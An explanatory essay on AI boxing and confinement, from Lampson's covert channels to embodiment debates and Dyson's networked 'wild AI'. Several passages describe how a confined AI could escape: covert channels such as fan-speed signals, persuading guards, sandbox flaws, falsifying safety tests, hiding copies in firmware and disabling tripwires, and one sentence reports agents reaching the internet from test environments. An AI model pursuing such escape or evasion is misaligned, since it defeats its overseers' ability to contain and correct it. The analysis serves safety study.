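# Can a Computer in a Box Have Human-Like Intelligence, and Can It Be Kept There?

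## What does it mean to keep an AI in a box?

AI boxing is the attempt to limit what an artificial intelligence can take in from the world and what it can do to the world. Many writers call it AI confinement or AI containment, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three names as synonyms. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers run untrusted programs inside restricted environments. It became a topic in AI because some researchers expect machines to match or exceed human intelligence, and do not expect the first such machines to be safe. Researchers disagree about whether a box could hold such a machine, and some people doubt that anything like human intelligence could arise in a box at all.

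A box is any arrangement that limits what an AI system can receive from the world and what it can do to the world. A locked room without cables is a box, and so is a configuration rule that blocks a web address. Confinement means keeping a system inside a box. A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information or influence passes in or out. Much of the discussion concerns one kind of box, the sandbox, which is a software environment that restricts a program's access to the computer and network it runs on.

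Training a modern AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model and run it. An owner therefore has to confine both the file of weights, which a thief could carry off on a drive, and the running system, which may act over its network connection even while the file is secure.

Running AI systems fall into two broad types. An oracle is allowed only to answer questions. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The same weights can serve as either an oracle or an agent, because the difference lies largely in what the surrounding software permits.

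### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical problem of confining a program is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. If a firm runs its accounts through a hired tax program, a miscalculation will at least appear in the figures, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

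Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Some are hard to recognise as storage. If the computer forbids one program to write to a file while another is reading it, a program can signal a yes or a no by whether it has the file open, and with three such files it can send a steady stream of bits to a partner. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, where it can encode a few bits in the amount. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a partner on the same machine can read the message from changes in the system's speed. Such a signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can send the message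 reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

Forbidding the confined program to call on any other program is enough to stop all of this. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", since even reading input or taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor (now usually called the operating system). He proposed instead letting the program call a supervisor that the customer trusts, and relying on the supervisor to find and block every channel. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. To block covert channels, the supervisor would have to make the program's visible behavior match the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. Accepting a leak and capping its rate would use fewer resources.

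How much a cap on output rate helps depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a program can send out a 128-bit cryptographic key in about two minutes, but a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years.

Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The same is true of AI, so a claim about whether "AI" can be confined is incomplete unless it specifies the box, its channels, and who runs it.

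Lampson's program, however, only carried out a method of leaking data that its owner had devised in advance, and it relied on the owner to receive the data outside. A sufficiently capable AI system could search for channels itself, and it would need no partner outside if it could reach another computer or talk to a person. The harm could also go beyond leaked data, since an AI system might use a channel to damage other machines or to get a guard to act for it.

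Later writers took up this larger problem. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, shifted attention from the hardware to the guard. He used a role-playing game in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered developing AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless because its makers could not observe it. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, replied to Chalmers by defining the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposing a protocol for a more secure box. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles and how people might control them.

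The people who design boxes do not promise much for them. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes his protocol will give researchers "a little more time". Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is no long-term solution. They want it as a laboratory tool for testing a system before anyone relies on it.

### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping what it wants

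Babcock and colleagues explain why a program might try to get out using a thesis known as "basic AI drives". According to this thesis, an advanced system with almost any goal will develop certain subgoals, including preserving itself and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything else. If that is right, a system might falsify its own safety tests or hide copies of itself in a device's built-in software even if nobody built it to be hostile. They allow that this prediction may be false, but suggest that it can still serve as an upper bound on how hard containment is.

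There are two ways to respond to a system that might behave like this. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. These usual names come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to a hypothetical system far better than the best humans in nearly every field.

Bostrom lists four kinds of capability control. Boxing restricts the system's channels to the outside. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals, for instance by offering rewards that only its keepers can provide. Stunting weakens the system itself, with slower hardware or less information. Tripwires are tests that run alongside the system and shut it down at signs of dangerous activity. Incentive methods don't quite fit this list, because a reward only restrains a system that wants it, so its keepers already need to know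 something about its motives.

Motivation selection overlaps heavily with what most researchers now call alignment, which means making a system want, or act as if it wanted, what its makers intend. Babcock and colleagues give two examples: value learning, in which the system learns what humans value and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their efforts. They say that a system with both properties would not need a box, but that developers are very unlikely to get both right on the first try.

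The two approaches can support each other. A system with full control of its own hardware might switch off a tripwire, so Babcock and colleagues propose walls inside the box as well as around it. The inner walls would keep the system from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are.

Keeping an AI in a box is different from oversight, which is people's ability to see what a system does, correct it and stop it. A tighter box can even reduce oversight if the restrictions that contain the system also prevent its supervisors from seeing what it does.

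### One model in three boxes

Suppose a bank owns the weights of a model that fixes software about as well as a good engineer, and the bank's payment program has a bug.

The strictest box is a sealed machine. The bank copies the faulty program onto a computer in a locked room, starts the model, and allows no network, screen or printer. The model may well repair the fault, but nobody can see or use the result. Some channels remain, because the machine still draws power and gives off heat and noise. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends hidden signals in Morse code by controlling the processor's cooling fan. The model also already has a good deal of information from its training data and the bank's own code. Babcock and colleagues note that cutting the network cable does not stop a system from tampering with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware itself. Eventually somebody from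 the bank will want to read the disk, and doing so turns the sealed machine into an oracle that has given one answer.

As an oracle, the model receives the faulty program as text and returns a corrected version, which an engineer reads and installs. The bank now gets its repair, but only as fast as the engineer can check and install it. The main open channel is the answer, which might contain a flaw that the engineer overlooks or an explanation that persuades the engineer to do something unwise. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that people remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering and may become dependent on the oracle, though he still considers oracles "strictly safer than general AIs".

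The bank can narrow the channel further by accepting only yes-or-no answers from the model. Twenty such answers can convey only one of about a million possible messages (2^20), which leaves the model little room to persuade anyone. But then the engineers must write the repairs themselves and use the model only to check them.

The loosest of the three boxes holds an agent. The bank gives the model a command line, access to the payment program, and a network connection with a filter that allows only a short list of addresses, including a server that distributes software components. Overnight the model finds the fault, downloads a missing component, tests the repair and installs it. No engineer has to stay up. This box leaves far more channels open than the others:

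- Every permitted address can carry information outward as well as inward, because a request for a page is itself a message. Yudkowsky mentions an "input-only" internet connection that can send arbitrary page requests as something a real AI could obviously use to get loose.
- The downloaded components bring in code and text that strangers wrote.
- Any password that the agent holds works wherever that password works.
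- The sandbox may have flaws of its own. When Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security holes, every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical one within the previous two years.

The test environments from which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in 2026 were boxes of this loosest grade.

Usefulness and exposure rise together across the three boxes, mostly because the path by which a repaired program reaches the bank could also carry a sabotaged one. But the bank could reduce its exposure and lose only a little of the benefit by taking an unneeded address off the list or requiring an engineer's approval before each installation. How much safety a given inconvenience provides is a practical question, and the answer will differ from one box to the next.

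### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "intelligence cannot be boxed" can mean any of three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The claim that an AI cannot be kept in a box can mean that general intelligence cannot form in isolation, because a mind needs an open world to develop in. This formation claim is close to the idea behind George Dyson's contrast between "wild" AI, which evolves in the world without direction, and "domesticated" AI, which people make for sale. Testing it requires looking at what systems have and haven't learned to do with little or no contact with the world. The answer also depends on what counts as isolation, since a model that loses its network connection after training on a vast amount of human writing was hardly isolated while it formed.

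The phrase can also mean that nobody can hold such an intelligence once it exists (the holding claim). Babcock and colleagues quote two well-known versions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's statement that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control" and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge's that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the same claim, drawing on the theory of what computers can calculate. LessWrong divides the difficulty into two questions, whether people can prevent a boxed system from interacting with the world and whether they can prevent it from talking them into letting it out. Mathematical proofs, experiments with guards and the record of real escapes all bear on the holding claim, but anyone using this evidence has to specify how capable the system is, how strict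 the box is and how long it must last. A box that fails against a superintelligence after ten years may be adequate for a week of tests on a weaker system.

Finally, the phrase can mean that nobody will keep a useful intelligence in a box, even if the box would work. The bank's engineers may know that the oracle is safer and still choose the agent because it works through the night. Babcock and colleagues see the same danger in the laboratory, where a researcher who runs into a limitation may break something essential to security to get around it. This usefulness claim depends on how companies and laboratories behave, what they gain by loosening a box, and what rules or liabilities might hold them back, so proofs about computation have no bearing on it.

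The three claims are logically independent. A human prisoner grew up among other people and may be unable to leave a cell, so a mind can need the world to form and still be held afterwards. Conversely, a system might learn everything it knows inside a simulation and then find a flaw in its sandbox. The formation claim would then be false, and the holding claim would be true of that box. And a bank could have a flawless box and leave it unused, which would support the usefulness claim without bearing on the other two.

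The report's two questions are connected at one point. If intelligence needed the open world continuously, and not only while it formed, a strict box would not have to hold a capable mind for long, because the mind would decline inside it. This is a stronger claim than that intelligence needs the open world to form, and it requires evidence about what happens to a capable system after it loses contact with the world.

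## Can a machine cut off from the world become intelligent?

Doubts that a mind could form inside a sealed machine are about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, the mathematician Alan Turing considered how to build a machine that learns. One way was to build a whole artificial person, with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands, and let it roam the countryside finding things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He preferred to start with a "brain" that had little or no body and give it tasks that need little contact with the outside world, such as chess, code-breaking and mathematics. He thought learning human languages would be more impressive, but it seemed to depend too much on senses and movement.

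Turing also wrote that a man who grows up in isolation develops no intellectual power, because people spend their first twenty years absorbing the techniques of others. So he worried both that a mind needs a body and that it needs a society. Later critics developed both worries, and some added that a mind needs to experiment.

### The case against a brain in a jar

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not acquire intelligence at all, because they have no body, childhood or cultural practice. He became a consultant to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1964 and later expanded a hostile report on AI into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) revives his argument, which starts from tacit knowledge, the skill that people have but cannot put into words. A cyclist who starts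 to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and for a given tilt, the radius of the turn should be proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not improve their riding. Dreyfus held that much of human expertise is like this and that people acquire it by growing up with a body in a culture.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a related conclusion from evolution. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects, and only a few hundred million more to get to people. He inferred that perceiving and moving in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once that is in place. His robots relied on what they sensed at the moment instead of a central model of their surroundings, and each layer of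 their control system linked sensing directly to action. One robot built in his laboratory wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, based his argument mainly on the role of society. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) attacked the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people would design a cleverer one, and so on until machines left humans far behind. He objected to the picture of a "brain in jar" whose intelligence could rise without limit whatever its situation. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not last more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. Most of what makes people capable lies in their books, tools and institutions,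 so improving the brain alone would help no more than speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Somebody has to run experiments, which take as long as cells take to grow. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

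Fjelland also argues that computers cannot handle causality because they cannot intervene in the world. Records can show that barometers fall before storms, but they cannot by themselves show whether forcing the needle down would bring rain. To find out, somebody has to force the needle down and see whether it rains.

Put together, these writers have a stronger argument than any of them has alone:

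- Much of what makes people intelligent is skill and causal knowledge that nobody can fully write down.
- People get it by acting in the world, with a body and among other people, and seeing what happens.
- Nothing else can supply it, whether explicit rules, records of what other people did, or a simulation.
- A machine without such a life therefore cannot become intelligent in the way that people are.

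The first two statements are plausible as descriptions of people. Most of the disagreement is about whether a machine can get the same knowledge some other way, because the conclusion fails if it can.

### Three ways of being cut off

A machine can be cut off from the world by lacking a body, by lacking live contact with the world while it learns, or by lacking live contact while people use it. Critics often fail to distinguish these kinds of isolation, although a machine can have one without the others.

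IBM's Watson program had no body and no internet connection when it beat the two best players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Fjelland reports that Watson worked from 200 million stored pages. A large language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. In the first stage of training, it uses a fixed collection of writing that doesn't respond to what it does. The same model may later browse the web as an agent. A household robot has a body, but engineers may have trained it mostly in a simulation.

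Dreyfus and Brooks were concerned mainly with bodies, and Chollet mainly with how a mind is raised, while Kelly's argument is largely about usefulness. He allows that an intelligence that never engages with reality "can have thoughts but not results", so it could still be very intelligent. His essay therefore supports the claim that nobody will keep a useful AI in a box more than the claim that intelligence cannot form in one.

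### Does it need a body?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by its typed answers to questions. This draws a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and he did not want to penalise a machine for its appearance. He also cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as evidence that education can succeed whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Her case is good evidence that no particular sense is essential, but weaker evidence that a mind can do without a body, since she had the use of her hands and learned language through touch.

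Dreyfus was right that experts cannot write down everything they know. This was a serious problem for the programs of his day, which followed explicit rules, but it is less of a problem for neural networks, which learn from examples. Nobody can list all the criteria for telling a cat from a dog, yet a network can learn the difference from labelled pictures. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, shows that computers can handle such tacit knowledge, but he argues that this knowledge belongs to an idealised "world of science" and not to the human world that Dreyfus had in mind. In doing so, he gives up the general claim that a machine cannot have tacit knowledge without a body, and he leaves open how much of the human world a machine can learn from examples.

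Brooks's evolutionary argument also supports a weaker conclusion than he drew. The long history of animal movement suggests that perceiving and moving are difficult, and progress in robotics has borne him out. But it doesn't follow that every reasoning system has to be built on those abilities. Language models learned to write essays and computer programs before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen. A defender of Brooks could say that these models get their foundations from the people who wrote their training text, all of whom had bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean that a machine can get those foundations without having a body itself.

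*Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users* (Bruiger, 2018) defines embodiment as a history of relations with an environment, developed through natural selection. Bruiger also holds that an organism maintains and reproduces itself, whereas a machine exists to produce something for its makers. By his definition, neither a borrowed body nor a robot's artificial one would make a machine embodied, and evolving a program inside a simulated world would not help. The definition makes the argument very hard to refute, but it also changes the conclusion. The argument gives a reason to doubt that a machine could have a life and priorities of its own, but much less reason to doubt that it could prove theorems or find faults in software. Bruiger himself allows for powerful tools with broad capabilities.

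### What could stand in for contact with the world?

The most detailed answer to Chollet is *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It responds to the example of children who grew up alone by arguing that evolution had no reason to produce a child who could develop without other people, because other people were always there. Similarly, the part of the brain that handles vision needs light in childhood to develop properly. Neither fact shows that it's impossible to build a mind that develops without company or light, just as engineers can make wheels even though evolution never gave an animal wheels for limbs.

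MIRI then uses a coin to show how a learner can be general without being magical. Suppose the coin may have any bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. After M heads and N tails, a formula called Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always answers 73 percent will do better at first on a coin with that bias, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred flips and, unlike the fixed rule, can adapt to any other bias. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI replies that the real world has regularities, so a method that can pick up many kinds of regularity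 is more general in the sense that matters in practice.

The coin example also shows a limit, because without any flips to learn from, the estimate from Laplace's rule stays at 1/2. MIRI accepts that any learner needs some experience. It objects only to the inference that a learner must therefore need so much experience that it slows everything down. The real issue is then how much experience is needed and what kind, which vary greatly between subjects.

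In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, the same way. Neither program had a body, a teacher or any human games to study. MIRI asks why general reasoning should be different, given that human civilization also taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens".

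AlphaGo Zero could learn by playing against itself partly because a program that enforces the rules of Go is a complete and exact copy of the world a Go player has to master. Every game ends with a correct result, and playing another takes very little time. Human civilization had no alien teachers, but people could learn from failed crops and collapsed bridges. Nobody has a program that can correctly determine whether a new drug or law will work. AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that intelligence always needs the open world, but it doesn't show that a machine could learn medicine by playing against itself.

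Kelly explains why a simulation is a weaker substitute outside games. A model can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and researchers can learn whether the omission matters only by checking the model against the real thing, which moves at its own pace. He grants that simulations can pick out the most promising experiments. In some fields, simulations and other calculations have done more. In 2017 MIRI asked why an advanced AI should not solve protein folding, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement. The predictions needed no new experiments, but they relied on old ones, because DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades.

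Language models depend chiefly on stored records as a substitute for direct experience. Writing describes other people's contact with the world, including their experiments and mistakes, and Chollet could reasonably call a model trained on it a product of civilization. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artifacts. Much of what Chollet says a person raised in the jungle would lack is techne, and a sealed machine with a good library already has a great deal of it in recorded form.

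Records can even help with cause and effect. The report of a drug trial describes what happened when somebody intervened, so a reader can learn that the drug works without giving it to anyone. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could also learn how to experiment by watching. They trained agents only to imitate recorded experts who first experimented and then used what they found. Once allowed to act, the agents could discover and use causal links that had never appeared in the records. This counts against Fjelland's claim that computers cannot handle causality. It also separates two of the kinds of isolation, since the agents needed no live contact while they learned but needed it afterwards to find out anything new.

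### What systems had done by late 2026

Mathematics needs less from the outside world than almost any other subject, and machines have done very well at it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

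Chollet has since helped create a test that bears more directly on his argument. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, puts a system into small game worlds without instructions. The system has to discover by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve all of the games, while the best score by a leading AI model at the launch in March 2026 was about half a percent. In September, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They differ because each run used a different harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models on equal terms, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (roughly, its working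 memory).

These scores are hard to reconcile with the view that a machine without a body or a childhood cannot cope with an unfamiliar situation. But they do not show that intelligence can form in isolation, because GPT-6 Astra was trained on a vast amount of human work before it played the games. The 37-point gap between the harnesses also gives Chollet some support, because the same model did much better with better equipment, which is roughly what he says about people.

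Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a model to control robots doing household chores, using about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots working in homes and much more data from other robots and the web. *π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025) reports that the robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data, though they made mistakes. Data from the web and other machines can therefore make up for some missing experience, but the company still needed real robots in real homes. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) still lists manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among the things that people do effortlessly and AI systems struggle with.

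David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is approaching the limit of what it can learn from human data in mathematics, programming and science. They argue that further progress requires systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions over long periods. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

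AlphaProof illustrates learning from experience but not from the open world, since a proof checker can run on a computer in a locked room. Silver and Sutton also have in mind rewards such as a person's exam results or health measurements, which have to come from outside the room. Whether their approach requires access to the outside world therefore depends on the subject the system is learning.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further. The French magazine Alliancy quoted him in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. In his talks, he has compared the visual data a child receives with the text used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000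 hours, and in that time the optic nerves have carried roughly 10^14 bytes, at about two million bytes per second. A large language model trains on about the same number of bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

The comparison illustrates how much sensory experience never gets into writing. It doesn't establish how much of that experience is necessary for intelligence, because successive moments of vision are highly repetitive and a byte of text may contain far more worth learning than a byte of visual data. Even if LeCun is right, engineers can put recordings of the world in the box. He objects to text as the main material for learning, and a system trained on recordings could meet that objection without ever having live contact with the outside world.

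### What would make it human-like?

A sceptic can accept all of these scores and still say that the machine's intelligence is not human-like. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what "human-like" means beyond "intelligent".

Intelligence might mean breadth of ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the broader the range of goals and environments. On this definition, both people and machines are intelligent only relative to an environment, and humans achieve very little in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that any way of weighting all the possible goals and environments to produce a single score is arbitrary. A high score in mathematics is therefore evidence of ability in mathematics, not in running a household. It would also be a mistake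 to conclude from one absurd error that a system isn't intelligent, since intelligent people fall for optical illusions.

"Human-like" might instead mean similar to us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do in tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas alongside mistakes that few people would make. Kelly expects the same, but because he thinks very human-like thought would have to run on something very like human tissue. He considers the difference an advantage, since people gain more from a mind that thinks differently. If these writers are right, Dreyfus and Fjelland may be correct that a computer without a human life will never have a human mind.

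That would be less significant than it sounds. The guards of a box need to know what the system inside can do, and its resemblance to a person is a poor guide to that. A system that cannot tell a joke or fold a shirt might still find a flaw in its sandbox. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that people can easily fail to see what an unfamiliar intelligence is up to, which could make the guards' job harder.

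### What a box would have to contain

If a system needs interaction to learn something, its makers must either put a suitable world inside the box or open the box during training. Which of these they can do depends on the subject. Go requires a small program, formal mathematics requires a proof checker, and software requires a computer on which the system can run and test its code. All of these work without an outside connection, so a sealed system could become very good at all three subjects, including software, which is the skill it would need to attack the sandbox.

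Biology and medicine are harder to learn in isolation. A system can learn part of them from records and simulations, as AlphaFold 2 showed, but eventually somebody has to run an experiment. If a person types in the result, the system does not need its own network connection. This keeps the channel to the outside narrow, but the system can learn only as fast as people run experiments and enter the results. Skills that depend on how people react, such as negotiating or teaching, require either live people or a convincing imitation of them, and live people are a channel to the outside.

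A large library lets a boxed system learn without a live connection, but it also makes the system harder to confine, because the system can use it to learn about computers, security and human weaknesses. A designer could leave those subjects out, but the system would probably be less useful.

None of this suggests that a capable system would lose its abilities once its keepers cut it off. Disconnecting a trained model does not change its weights, so an intact copy can do next year what it can do today. Its information about the world goes out of date, and without new experience it may stop making discoveries in fields that depend on experiment. But a model with fixed weights does not lose skills through lack of practice, as people do, so its keepers could not rely on isolation to weaken it.

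## What did George Dyson mean by wild AI?

Dreyfus, Chollet and Kelly asked what a machine in a room would lack. George Dyson, a historian of science and technology, was more interested in the network outside the room. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (2019), a talk to a small meeting of scientists and scholars, he called himself a naturalist who wanted to know about AI that evolves in the wild. He said he had no interest in domesticated AI, "the stuff that people are trying to sell".

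Dyson did not define either term much further. His examples suggest that a wild system is one that nobody designs as a whole and nobody directs. He uses "evolves" loosely, since his examples don't include programs that copy themselves and mutate. He also uses "domesticated" less strictly than biologists do. Most of his reasoning is in *The Third Law*, an essay from the same year (2019).

### From coded machines to networks

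Dyson's essay starts with a 1949 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), that control systems would pass beyond human control. The first digital computers with stored programs arrived at about the same time and seemed to prove him wrong, because they needed constant supervision and did what programmers had written. Dyson agrees that people keep control as long as computers need human programmers, but he doubts that the most important kind of computing still works this way.

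Dyson contrasts digital computing, which applies exact logic to strings of separate symbols, with analog computing, which works on continuous quantities such as voltages. For example, the digital way to find the middle of a road is to measure its width and divide by two, which gives an answer to the nearest unit on the ruler. The analog way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half. He regards nervous systems as analog computers. Their complexity lies in how their parts connect, and they contain no code that anybody could edit.

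He then argues that large networks of digital machines have begun to compute as analog computers do. Each machine still runs exact code, but the network as a whole responds to how often things happen and how strongly they are connected, so a single bit hardly matters. Dyson writes that "bits are the new electrons", because engineers who work with vacuum tubes likewise think about the flow of current and ignore individual electrons.

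His argument has four steps:

- People control a coded machine because they can change its program.
- A large network computes statistically, and no program governs the whole of it.
- A network that starts by mapping some activity comes to control that activity.
- People can therefore lose control to a network even if they wrote the code for every machine in it.

### Control without a controller

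Dyson's clearest example is a live traffic map. Drivers use the map for free, and in exchange their cars transmit their speed and location. If an accident slows the main road, the map shows the low speeds and drivers turn off into side streets. The side streets fill up, the map changes again, and later drivers stay on the main road. The map influences the traffic it measures, although nobody in a control room directs the cars.

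Dyson finds the same pattern in older systems. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, an air-defence network whose operators needed a live picture of commercial flights to pick out hostile aircraft. SAGE led to Sabre, the first integrated system for booking airline seats in real time. Sabre began as a map of available seats and, according to Dyson, came to control where and when airliners flew. A college social network starts as a record of who knows whom, which students update themselves, and soon they conduct their friendships through it. His most ambitious example is a machine that collects every book, email and video to map what everything means to people. He expects such a machine to start constructing meaning, and in time to control it.

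If the intelligence is in the network as a whole, there is no single machine to put in a box. The traffic system consists of phones, servers, roads and the decisions of thousands of drivers. Sealing off one phone would make no difference, so containing the system would mean sealing off the whole city. The people who might have guarded the system are also part of it.

But a system without a controller can still be shut down. A company that collects the traffic reports on its servers can turn the servers off, or stop recommending a particular street. Sabre is also an awkward example for Dyson, who said in the talk that nobody can change a bit in an analog control system and get a different outcome. American Airlines, which owned Sabre, changed some code to list its own flights ahead of its rivals' on travel agents' screens, and this brought it extra bookings until regulators restricted the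 practice in 1984.

Owners don't control everything, though. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis spoke at the same meeting, and in *Emergences* (2019) he gave the example of conspiracy groups on Facebook. Nobody at the company decided to encourage them, he said, but they grew out of its business model.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so it always depends on whose goals are in question and at what level. By this definition, the company may have full control of its map while the residents of a side street lose control of the traffic outside their homes, even though no AI has gained the control they lost. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control in this way through disruption alone, and to systems far less capable than a superintelligence.

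This part of Dyson's argument is sound, and a box would not solve the problem it describes. Confining a trained model is a different problem, because the model's weights are a file in a known place. Dyson wrote that most artificial neural networks were simulations run on digital computers, and he contrasted them with the networks that evolved in nature. So the traffic map is a reason to worry about what happens when millions of people rely on a model's answers, but not a reason to doubt that a sealed room could hold the model.

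### The dispute over analog computing

Dyson's talk relied more than his essay did on the difference between continuous and discrete quantities, which he explained with an analogy from the mathematics of infinity. A line contains infinitely many points, and if you cut it in half, each half contains just as many. The whole numbers are also infinite, but their infinity is smaller. Dyson compared organisms to the line and digital machines to the whole numbers, no matter how many transistors people add. He thought machines could have "the things we have" only once they moved to the continuous side.

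Hillis asked whether he was making too much of the distinction, and Dyson replied, "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it." Hillis regarded the choice between analog and digital as an engineering matter. Every real signal contains noise, meaning random variation. Analog systems generally deal with it by filtering out some frequencies, and digital systems by allowing only certain signal levels. Either kind can represent a quantity as precisely as an engineer likes, though in practice digital methods reach higher precision and use a great deal of power. Hillis also rejected the analogy with the line, because half of an analog signal has proportionally twice as much noise.

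Two physicists at the meeting supported him. Neil Gershenfeld said that precision in an analog system has an exact price, since reducing the random variation takes proportionately more power. Seth Lloyd said that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had settled the question in the 1940s. Shannon's formula for the most information that a noisy continuous channel can carry, in bits per second, is:

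C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second. The line's voltage can take infinitely many values in theory, but the receiver can tell only a limited number of them apart.

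Dyson answered that he was also thinking of how nature builds very intelligent systems without any digital programming. Rodney Brooks, also at the meeting, had already said that what matters is how a system is organised, whether it is analog or digital. Hillis complained that people use "analog" for several unrelated things: continuous signals, a structure that resembles what it represents (as a map does), and instructions built into a machine's structure instead of stored separately.

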